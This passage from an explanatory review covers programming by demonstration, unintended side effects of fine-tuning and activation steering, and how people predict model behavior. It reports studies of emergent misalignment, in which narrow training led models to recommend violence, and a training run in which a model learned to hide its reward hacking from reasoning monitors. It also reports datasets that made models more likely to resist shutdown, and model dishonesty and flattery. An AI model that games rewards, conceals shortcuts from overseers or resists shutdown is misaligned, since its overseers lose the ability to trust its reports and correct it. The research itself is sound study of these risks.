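Newer systems use a language model to interpret recorded demonstrations. Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) built *ALLOY*, a browser extension that records someone doing a task on the web and turns the recording into a diagram of steps. If a shopper looks up the iPhone 17 Pro on Apple's website and then searches for reviews on Reddit, the diagram has boxes for the specifications, the reviews and so on. Each box contains written instructions for an AI agent, and the shopper can rewrite, delete or reconnect the boxes.

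To reuse the diagram, she types something like "now I want to search for Huawei Mate 60 Pro instead of iPhone". One agent replaces the details specific to the first task with placeholders, such as one for the product name, and another fills them in for the new task. The same problem arose in Turvy with Kate's "88". ALLOY has two advantages over Turvy. Its language models can recognize "iPhone 17 Pro" as a product, and the user tells them in a sentence what should change.

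Twelve people aged 20 to 24 tried ALLOY. Each wrote social media posts, planned a trip and gathered news about immigration rules, doing one task by demonstration, one by building the diagram by hand and one by writing a prompt for a single agent. Nine were satisfied with their first result when demonstrating, ten when building the diagram and seven when prompting. All twelve then adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task within two tries.

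Li and colleagues conclude that demonstration outperformed both alternatives. On the two harder tasks, participants rated it significantly better than prompting overall (6.13 against 4.00 out of 7) and less demanding. But the first-try results don't establish a ranking of the three methods, because with only twelve people, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The adaptation result is more encouraging, though the second task always had the same structure as the first, so nobody had to handle a case that required different steps.

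ALLOY couldn't have represented such a case well anyway, since it doesn't yet support conditions or loops. If the insurance clerk recorded a claim with no police report, she could write "if there is a police report, attach it" into one of the boxes, but the system wouldn't have learned that condition from her recording.

Only two of ALLOY's twelve participants noticed the diagram changing while they demonstrated, even though it was in a panel beside the web page. Most said they wanted control over how ALLOY generated the diagram, but they were busy doing the task. Cypher's participants had similarly missed the connection between Eager's icon and its green highlights. Several ALLOY participants corrected their diagrams later, for instance after seeing that an agent had used the wrong departure details for a trip. An editable workflow seems to help people most once they have a result to look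 at.

Demonstrations can also mislead a language model. Xing and colleagues found that recordings helped with vague requests overall, but performance fell on some tasks. In one task, the model had to make a title and subtitle consistent. It passed all three attempts without a demonstration but failed all three when given a plain list of recorded actions, because it confused the steps for the title with the steps for the subtitle. When the steps were grouped under named subgoals, it passed two of three.

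Two of the precisely worded tasks are even closer to the old failures. Their demonstrations contained coordinates or colors that didn't match the request. The model succeeded without a demonstration and failed with one, however the researchers formatted it. Despite the clear instruction, it copied an incidental detail of the example, as a macro recorder would. This happened in only two of 42 tasks, with one model, but it shows that knowing what people usually mean doesn't always stop a model from being too literal.

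### Doing it by hand first

*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave people a choice between showing a computer what they wanted and describing it in words. The 18 participants, mostly data journalists, tried to reproduce maps published in *The Washington Post*. Half were near-novices in JavaScript, though some of these were expert mapmakers. Each participant used three tools: a map editor whose menus and sliders wrote the code, the same editor with a box for typing requests to GPT-5, and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and no map editor.

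All 18 participants finished within the 30-minute limit with either version of the map editor, but only nine did with Copilot alone. When they could use both menus and typed requests, they made just 6.14% of their edits through requests, and some never typed one. They usually knew which menu they needed, so describing the change in words felt like an extra step.

Adding the request box didn't make people faster. The median time was 7 minutes 11 seconds with it and 5 minutes 17 seconds without it, though chance could explain the difference. The comparison with Copilot favors the map editor in some ways, since Ziegler and colleagues used an editor designed for this kind of work. Unlike Copilot, the editor can't produce a program that fails to display a map. Copilot also sometimes undid earlier progress when someone asked for a new change.

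Some requests resembled programming by demonstration. Several participants styled one layer of a map by hand and then asked GPT-5 to do the same to another layer. One had finished a layer of 2024 election results and asked for the 2020 layer to match, adjusted for the different scale of its data. The finished layer served as the example, and the participant used the request to specify which parts to carry over and which to adapt. GPT-5 got most of it right but missed three settings, including the opacity. The participant could tell from the map that something was wrong and fixed the settings by hand.

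That is probably the most favorable situation for teaching by example with a language model. The person had just done the task, so she knew what the result should look like. She could check the resulting picture at a glance and correct the settings directly. Even so, participants had little patience for errors when they delegated repetitive work, since checking and fixing the result could easily cancel out the time saved. Many stopped making requests after one or two failures.

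### Which of the old failures are left?

The biggest reduction has been in failures where the system lacked a concept the teacher took for granted. Turvy's users had to learn to describe an author by the punctuation, which nobody has to do for a language model. Repair has also become easier in systems that store what they learned as text, because the user can change a sentence, whereas Sheepdog's administrators had to record everything again. CoScripter already allowed this kind of editing, so the improvement isn't entirely due to language models.

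We can't say how much either has shrunk, because none of these studies compared an old system with a new one using the same people and tasks. Eager and ALLOY had similar success rates in their tests, but Eager's users were making short edits on a Macintosh, while ALLOY's were planning trips on live websites. The newer tasks are plainly harder, which is better evidence of progress than any of the success rates.

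Overgeneralization seems to be a bigger problem than it used to be. Older systems often failed by being too narrow, like the Familiar program that uploaded one file sixty times. GPT-4's comment filters removed too much, and users found it hard to narrow them. A system with a concept of "insult" can apply it to comments nobody showed it, and the user will want to keep some of those.

All of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, and better models should fix some of the problems. When a filter keeps a comment that the user pasted in as an example of what to remove, the model has failed to use information it was given. Such failures should become rarer, but they haven't disappeared. By OpenAI's own figures, ChatGPT still missed more than a quarter of users' preferences in 2026.

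A better model can't recover information that the teacher never gave. Suppose the property manager deletes apologies because her lawyer warned that they could count as admitting fault. Most people would apologize to a tenant whose ceiling had fallen in, so a model that is very good at predicting what people usually want would include an apology. Her three rewrites of routine messages don't rule that out. The model could check with her, but otherwise, as it gets better at predicting what people generally want, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be about what she in particular wants.

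Those mistakes will also be harder to find. If one draft in three is wrong, a manager who reads three drafts has about a 70% chance of seeing a bad one. If one in fifty is wrong, her chance is about 6%, and she will probably conclude that the assistant has understood her.

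## What else changes when one behavior of a model is corrected?

The model may write shorter drafts, as the property manager wanted, but also leave out the question asking tenants which room a leak is in. A change that the person correcting the model didn't intend is a side effect.

Side effects happen because the same weights can affect several behaviors. In a toy model with two weights, suppose the amount of detail in a reply is *w*₁ + *w*₂ and the number of questions it asks is *w*₁. Its developers train it on shorter replies until detail has dropped by 1. Lowering *w*₂ by 1 would achieve this without changing the number of questions. But ordinary training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and the two weights have equal effects, so each drops by 0.5. The model therefore asks fewer questions, although the training didn't target questions.

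Both solutions fit the examples equally well, so the examples are again ambiguous, this time about what the weights should be. More generally, a small training step on behavior A changes behavior B by an amount proportional to *g*A · *g*B, where each *g* lists how strongly every weight affects that behavior. With billions of shared weights, this product is unlikely to be exactly zero. We can't tell from the formula alone whether a typical side effect is large enough to matter, so researchers have had to measure it.

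### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In the best-known case, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of replies containing code with security holes that the replies didn't mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that some answers recommended violence as a way to make quick cash or argued for the eradication of humanity.

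Practice at writing code probably wasn't the cause, because two comparison models trained on code behaved normally. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on code as insecure as the original model's, but the researchers had changed the requests so that the user had an innocent reason for wanting it, a computer security class.

Eight questions is a very short test. Domingues and colleagues point out that the measured rate depends on which questions researchers pick, which model grades the answers and what cutoff it uses. Training can also damage a model, and its confused answers may then look malicious. Their benchmark has 3,202 items on eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. It also tracks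 whether the model has become less capable.

They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets that can cause the effect. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with sound answers, and these showed almost no increase in misconduct. This is good news for anyone making well-meant corrections, though the researchers ran each combination only once. The benchmark also tests for serious misconduct, so it wouldn't detect that a model had stopped asking about leaks.

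Good examples don't all seem equally safe to train on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most upvoted answers in one set and the most downvoted in another. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. A good forum answer may lack the caution that developers trained into a chatbot, so training on thousands of such answers could reduce that caution. Zhang and colleagues didn't rule out other explanations.

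Harmless examples can also change a model's behavior far beyond their subject. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for about 200 species of bird. It then answered some unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "write as people did in the 1800s". A person would assume the first rule, but a model trained on a lot of nineteenth-century prose may learn the second just as easily.

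### Is this ordinary generalization?

Researchers disagree about why narrow training spreads so far. Some argue that the model can already write in the voice of many kinds of people, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious "persona". Others emphasize the intent that the examples imply, which would explain why the security class made a difference. Still others argue that a broad change may be easier to learn in training than a narrow one. Domingues and colleagues note that each account is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to test them against one another.

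Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalization and can be predicted before training. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

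That relationship is strong, but it overstates how well anyone could predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported results from each model's best-performing layer. Another language model assigned the scores, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with a person's.

They also changed the format of three of the training sets while keeping the content, for example by turning advice into code. This alone reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. So the format of the examples partly determines where the model applies what it learned. If the same holds for harmless lessons, fine-tuning on the manager's emails would affect other emails more than spreadsheets, even if both are about the same tenants.

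Some of their other results are hard to explain with the "persona" account. If every such model had acquired the same malicious character, the direction in its activations associated with misconduct should be similar whatever the training data. The directions were similar for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its misconduct increased. A repair that works on one model can therefore worsen another that seems to have the same problem.

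I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. Distance from the training data predicts where the misconduct will turn up, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to violent advice. A persona or an implied intent might still explain that.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence about the mechanism by comparing models' activations before and after fine-tuning. Training had shifted the activations for unrelated prompts in much the same direction as those for the training prompts. They also tried several schedules for the size of the training steps, to see if any would teach the narrow task equally well with less effect on other behavior. None made a meaningful difference, which suggests that developers can't avoid the problem just by adjusting how quickly the model learns.

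### Odd habits from a few hundred examples

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to ordinary correction than training on insecure code. Developers add a batch of sensible examples to fix one behavior, and the model also picks up a strange new habit. The researchers worked mainly with Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, because its developers had released all of its fine-tuning examples, about 940,000 in total.

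One batch of about 11,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 to push back when a user was wrong. Around 250 of these asked when somebody had invented something he hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct reply was that he didn't. But when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that he had.

All 250 examples were correct, but none contained a question of this form with a true premise, so they also fit the rule "deny that the person invented it". The moderator's filter had the same problem when its examples were all comments she had removed.

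Murray and colleagues traced several other habits to the training data:

| Examples in the training data | Pattern that nobody intended | Resulting habit |
|---|---|---|
| 220 prompts about who made the model | The answer was always Ai2 | Sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models |
| About 2,000 uses of the word "elucidate" | 85% came from one set of coding problems | Wrote code in reply to formally worded questions |
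| A math set of about 64,000 examples | 23% of prompts used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of replies used a Python math tool | Pretended to use the tool more often when a question contained LaTeX |

To test whether the data caused the habit on the invention questions, they trained new models with different mixtures of examples. Removing the false-premise questions made the models less likely to deny true inventions, as did adding questions with true premises and correct answers. The correction survived both changes, with every version still rejecting more than 90% of the false claims.

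Leaving out the rest of the pushback batch also made the models less likely to deny facts. The harm from those 250 examples therefore depended partly on thousands of others added for a related purpose, and a person who checked only the 250 would have found nothing wrong with them.

Another of their tests is relevant to anyone who wants shorter replies. Some of Tülu 3's training prompts used a particular layout and asked for one-word answers. The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into that layout without asking for short answers. The replies became 70% shorter on average, often with no reasoning at all, and accuracy fell by 14%. The same change barely affected another model, Qwen2-7B, so the layout hadn't simply made the questions harder.

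Commercial models show similar behavior. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The researchers found such cases with an automated search that keeps refining the prompts most likely to trigger them, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see them. Without access to the companies' training data, the researchers couldn't confirm the cause.

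Of the fine-tuning results, this one applies best to well-meant corrections. The examples were accurate and their purpose was reasonable. A few hundred were enough, even though they made up less than 0.03% of the data, but the result doesn't show that three would be enough.

### When fixing one problem creates another

Developers sometimes discover such a trade-off only after release. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on material meant to improve its business skills and its resistance to adversarial agents. The company later found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehavior, and left the training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

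Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new model was considerably more honest than its predecessor but somewhat worse at handling adversarial situations and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. He thought the likely reason was that the new model lacked some of the earlier model's training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. If he is right, that training had made the earlier model both harder to trick and less honest, and Anthropic couldn't remove one effect without losing some of the other. In 2025, OpenAI publicly withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too flattering.

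A correction can also change a model's reports about its behavior more than the behavior itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, or getting a good score without properly doing the task. None of Google's released models came from this run.

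The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the answers that go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

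If the 26% figure roughly reflects the increase in hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, roughly four times as many. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often.

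Someone correcting drafts by hand could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager's assistant keeps writing "I couldn't open the repair log", and she deletes the sentence each time because tenants don't need to read it. She wants the assistant to consult the log, but her corrections reward it just as much for leaving the sentence out and guessing. Google's result came from thousands of automated judgments, so it doesn't show how quickly deletions like hers would teach the assistant to guess.

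### Turning one behavior up or down

Activation steering seems more precise than fine-tuning. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how precise steering is by steering one behavior at a time and measuring the effect on all the others.

The researchers listed 67 behaviors, from conciseness to refusing harmful requests, and used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each behavior from contrasting prompts. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these directions reliably changed the intended behavior.

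They then ran each model on 96 prompts, which included vague requests, coding problems and messages from upset customers. For each direction, they generated four replies to every prompt at each of five steering strengths. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. They measured the size and sign of each effect by the slope of the score against steering strength. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

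| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors that steering reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 | 1,676 | 1,562 |
| Side effects per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Pairs of behaviors with opposite effects on each other | 39 | 95 | 53 |

Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The typical one moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, which a user might not notice in a single reply, but the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so merely disturbing the model didn't cause these effects.

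A single trade-off, between elaborating and being terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects in all three models. Initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help all increased when a model was steered toward elaborating and decreased when it was steered toward terseness. The manager's imaginary "brevity" slider would move her drafts toward the terse end. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects, so besides shortening the drafts, the slider would probably also make the model offer less unprompted.

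### Why similar directions don't mean similar effects

A developer can compare a new direction with the directions for other behaviors before using it, but low similarity doesn't reliably mean little interference. Ong and colleagues found that the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests did not predict the effect on refusals.

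The side effect between two behaviors often depends on which one is steered. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behavior significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness, for example, made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Steering a model toward one behavior can strengthen a second, even though steering toward the second weakens the first. This only requires that the direction that produces a behavior differ from the signal that reveals it. Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. Its thoroughness is 2*x* − *y*, and its tendency to disclose uncertainty is *y*. Steering toward thoroughness adds 1 to both numbers, which raises thoroughness and disclosure by 1 each. Steering toward disclosure adds 1 to *y* only, which raises disclosure by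 1 and lowers thoroughness by 1. The similarity between the two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results.

Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two roles separately. It needs no steered replies, only between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary ones per model:

1. For each behavior *j*, they trained a probe *r*ⱼ, a set of weights that estimates from the model's activations how strongly a reply shows that behavior.
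2. They fitted a matrix *W* that predicts activations in a later layer, where the probes work, from activations in the layer where steering takes place.
3. To forecast the effect of steering direction *v*ᵢ on behavior *j*, they calculated (*Wv*ᵢ) · *r*ⱼ. A positive result means that behavior *j* should increase.

For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. This improvement would help a developer decide what to test first, but a simple list of which behaviors tend to be sensitive was better at finding the largest effects.

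All of these scores depend on a language model's judgment. A second model largely agreed with the first, but when people rated replies without knowing how each was produced, their ratings matched the model's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviors. Steering probably does have many side effects, since the contrast with random directions is so large, but the exact percentages are less certain.

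### Less caving, less correcting

Steering a model away from a fault can also remove useful behavior that depends on the same tendency. Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, and people may reasonably want to stop this. But the same objection sometimes prompts a model to fix a wrong answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) measured both effects by asking models multiple-choice questions and then replying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

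Steering Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answer when challenged reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to 0.0%. It also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy after the challenge didn't change, because the two effects roughly canceled out.

Lee gives a formula that shows why. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, a challenge changes accuracy by

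(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

On similar questions, the model's first answer was right about 66% of the time. Before steering, the formula gives 0.34 × 0.138 − 0.66 × 0.061, a gain of about 0.7 percentage points. After steering, it gives 0.34 × 0.015, or about 0.5 points. Steering eliminated caving and barely changed accuracy, so a developer who tracked only one of these measures would not see that the model had almost stopped correcting itself.

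In this test, Lee had the model answer without writing out any reasoning. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word) before its final answer, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers without any steering, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. Caving and correcting also seemed to depend less on a shared signal in that setting, so steering might separate them better, but Lee didn't test this. Steering had a weak effect or none in the two other models tested, so the result clearly illustrates a possible side effect but is a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

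Steering can also make a model worse at the task itself. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called Auto Steer, which turns a request such as "be empathetic" into changes to a model's internal features. They tried 14 such requests on 171 exam questions. With Auto Steer, the smaller of two Llama models got 46% of the questions right, compared with 66% when the researchers put the request in the prompt instead. The larger model got 73% with Auto Steer and 87% with prompting.

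Prompting looks much safer here, but it also changed the replies less, and a method that barely changes anything will naturally have few side effects. On a five-point scale of how well replies matched the request, the larger model scored 3.09 with no request, 3.11 with prompting and 3.57 with Auto Steer. Steering also reduced accuracy much more for some requests than for others. The smaller model got 61% of its answers right when steered toward concise replies, but only 25% when steered toward "educational" ones.

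### Changing a single fact

Correcting one fact should sometimes change a model's other answers. If the manager's building has a new owner, the assistant should also change its answer about who signs the lease, but not about who owned the building last year. Researchers who edit facts directly in a model's weights call these further consequences ripple effects. An edit that only makes the sentence "Ms. Okafor owns the building" more probable might leave the lease answer out of date or wrongly change the answer about last year's owner.

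The 220 prompts about Tülu 3's maker are an example of ordinary fine-tuning spreading a fact too far, since a true statement about one model led to false statements about others. A manager can usually avoid this by putting the new owner's name in the prompt or a saved memory. The assistant still has to infer the consequences, but the correction doesn't alter what it learned about other buildings.

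### From three rewrites to three hundred

While the manager's corrections stay in a prompt, the results on fine-tuning don't apply, but the corrections can still have side effects within the conversation. If all three rewrites happened to cut a question about the repair, the assistant may infer that she wants such questions left out. Ong and colleagues also cite research in which making a conversational agent more concise made it seem less expert. If she removes the examples, though, the side effects should stop.

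There is little other evidence from prompts. The requests in Sprejer and colleagues' prompts didn't reduce accuracy, and when Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, it caved and corrected itself about as often as before. Both experiments used instructions rather than a few rewritten replies.

The situation changes if a company trains a model on corrections from many people. Three rewrites from each of a hundred property managers would make 300 examples, more than the roughly 250 that taught Tülu 3 to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Each manager would have checked only three, and if most had been shortening routine replies, very few of the 300 would contain a question about the leak that was worth keeping.

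## How well can people foresee the side effects?

If the hundred property managers knew that their rewrites would teach a model to stop asking about leaks, any of them could add a few replies that still ask about them. But they would have to guess what a model will infer from three hundred emails. Studies of home automation have found that people have trouble predicting a system's behavior even when it follows a rule they can read in full.

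### Rules in plain words

Many smart-home products let people write "if this, then that" rules, such as "if I get home after dark, turn on the hall light". Researchers call this trigger-action programming. The system follows the rule exactly and infers nothing from examples, yet people disagree about what a rule means.

*Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) links these disagreements to differences among triggers and actions that the word "if" doesn't show. Some triggers are events, which happen at a particular moment, like arriving home, and others are states, which last for a while, like being at home. Actions also differ in how long they last. Sending a message is over at once, brewing coffee takes a few minutes and then stops, and a light stays on until something turns it off. In the paper's two user studies, people interpreted the same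 rules inconsistently and made mistakes when they wrote rules to produce a given behavior.

| What the person overlooks | Rule or rules | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger lasts for a while | If I'm within a mile of a pizza shop, order a pizza | The system orders pizza after pizza |
| The action has no end | If it's raining, turn on the hall light | The light stays on after the rain stops |
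| Two rules conflict | If I get home, lock the door; if I get home, unlock the door | The person thinks the door is locked, but it isn't |
| One rule sets off another | If a message mentions water, mark it urgent; if a message is urgent, text the plumber | A question about the water bill summons the plumber |

The pizza rule comes from *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019). The system checks its rules repeatedly, so it can place a new order at every check until the person walks away. Brackenbury and colleagues identified ten classes of bug like this one and showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which had a bug. For most of the classes, people found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it had a bug, which is when a correct prediction would help most.

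People's success depends heavily on the scenario. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 447 people and, among other tasks, had them write policies for how a smart home should behave. The share who wrote a suitable policy ranged from zero in some scenarios to over 90% in others. A single error rate for home automation would therefore mostly reflect which scenarios the researchers chose.

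Participants also didn't always mind the patterns that automated tools flag as faults. Someone might be happy for the plumber to hear about every mention of water. If researchers choose the list of faults and score people against it, they may mistake a difference in taste for a failure of foresight.

Rules that people wrote for themselves also provide some evidence. Nandi and Ernst ran an automated checker on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home automation system, and found that 80% had too few triggers to work correctly. Some users may have been careless, but many probably didn't think of the situations in which their rule would fail to run.

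Better wording can help. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, gave non-experts eight scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules, and asked whether the rules would achieve the goal. Some rules used "if", while others used "when" for events and "while" for states, as in "when I get home, while it is dark, turn on the hall light". People understood the rules with "when" and "while" better. There was also some evidence that explaining how the system repeatedly checks its rules helped people spot the ones that wouldn't work.

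But *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) still describes non-programmers as often mixing up events and states. A clearer conjunction can also only help when there is a written rule to put it in, and the manager's three rewrites contain no "if".

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Without a rule to read, people have to judge a language model by what they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how far people extrapolate from a single answer. It uses the term "human generalization function" for a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given its answer to another.

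In a survey by Vafa and colleagues, each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgments, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

When the researchers paired questions at random in a pilot, most answers didn't change people's estimates at all. People might take a model's correct answer in college physics as a sign that it can do elementary math, but not as a sign of how well it knows Japanese literature. They then used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, so such changes are more common in the final data than they would be in everyday use.

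These habits were regular enough for software to predict. BERT, a small language model from 2018, did this better than larger and newer models after training on the survey answers.

People then used these beliefs to decide which questions to give a model. When mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better. Surprisingly, the trend reversed when mistakes were serious, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose for them. After a short interaction, people were too confident in the largest models.

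A better model can do worse, and arithmetic shows how. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Someone who believes the model will be right with probability *b* should use it only if *b* − (1 − *b*)*c* is above zero, which means *b* > *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer loses 9 points, she should be more than 90% sure the model will be right.

Now suppose she watches a strong model solve a hard problem and becomes 95% sure that it can handle 100 related questions. It gets 85 right, so she gains 85 points and loses 15 × 9 = 135, for a net loss of 50. A weaker model gets her first question wrong, so she doesn't use it and loses nothing. If she had lost only 1 point per mistake, she would have gained 70 points overall with the strong model.

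Models have improved greatly since that study, and fewer mistakes would reduce the losses. But people would still need to know where the remaining mistakes are, and a long run of good answers may make them less likely to look.

The finding that most answers didn't change people's minds may be more relevant to side effects. People who think two questions are unrelated have no reason to expect that correcting the answer to one will affect the other. Many of the side effects that researchers have found in fine-tuned models link things that seem unrelated, such as formal wording and replies written in code. This is an inference, though, because Vafa and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the effect of changing a model.

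### Can experts tell from the training data?

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-learning researchers on that kind of prediction. Each dataset contained about 150 prompts and replies, and training on it made a small language model more likely to show one of eight behaviors outside the dataset's subject, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

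Twenty-five researchers each read nine datasets. They saw ten examples from each and could open the rest. For each dataset, they picked which of the eight listed behaviors they thought it would cause and said how confident they were.

One of the nine was an attention check, in which the examples openly showed the behavior. Four people got it wrong, and Ye and colleagues excluded them. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. Excluding the four was reasonable, but it probably made the group look slightly better at the task than all 25 were.

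Ye and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways. They had selected each dataset for its effect on one target behavior, and planned to count a prediction as correct only if the participant named that behavior. After the study, they found that many of the datasets also caused other behaviors on the list, so their main scoring counts predictions of those behaviors as correct too.

| What counts as correct | Random guess | Always answering "resists shutdown" | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
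|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target behavior | 12.5% | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any listed behavior that the dataset caused | 50% | 67% | 63% | 86% |

Under the broader scoring, a random guess is right half the time because the average dataset caused about four of the eight behaviors. The researchers made about 106 correct predictions, compared with 84 expected from guessing. When only the target behavior counted as correct, they made about 35, compared with 21 expected from guessing. Both differences are probably too large to be luck, but they are only about a quarter of the possible improvement over guessing under the broader scoring and about a tenth under the narrower one.

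The "always answering" column follows from Ye and colleagues' figures, though they didn't include it. About 67% of the study's datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. They think this is because the original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and fine-tuning on almost any of these datasets made it more willing to engage. Someone who ignored the data and always predicted more resistance would have beaten the researchers under the broader scoring, although the participants had no way of knowing that.

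The same quirk inflates the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. When it missed the target behavior, it usually answered "resists shutdown", which accounts for most of the 29-point gap between its two scores. That answer may have been well-founded, or it may have been a lucky default. Under the narrower scoring, which gives hardly any credit for it, the model was still nearly three times as accurate as the researchers. However, larger models weren't always better among those that Ye and colleagues tested.

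### How hard were these datasets?

The datasets came from a collection designed to look ordinary but have effects that readers wouldn't expect. So the 63% figure doesn't estimate how often experts can predict the effects of training data in general.

The researchers' accuracy varied a lot between datasets. Ye and colleagues had asked three language models to pick out each dataset's target behavior. The researchers scored 24 percentage points above chance on the datasets where all three models succeeded, but only 5 points above chance where all three failed. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two labels, but its chart and the surrounding text support the order given here.) The researchers also did better on datasets that looked artificial. Among datasets of similar difficulty for the models, they scored 22 points above chance on the least natural ones and 7 points above on the most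 natural.

Even a perfect reader might not have scored 100%. Some of the datasets don't produce the same side effect when someone repeats the training, and many of the effects were modest.

In other ways the task was easier than real life. The participants knew that every dataset had a side effect, and they always had a list of eight options to choose from. Ye and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a harder version, in which it had to suggest four possible side effects without a list. For 19% of the datasets in the whole collection, none of its suggestions matched the target behavior.

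More time might have helped them. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in 65% of cases they looked only at the first ten examples. But reading every example closely may not be enough when the effect depends on how the examples fit together.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, described such a case in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His group trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favorite composer. No single fact identified anyone, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics. Evans conceded that a person might guess who the facts described because Hitler is so famous. But the model could presumably do the same with someone almost no reader would recognize, and his group got a similar effect with early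 US presidents.

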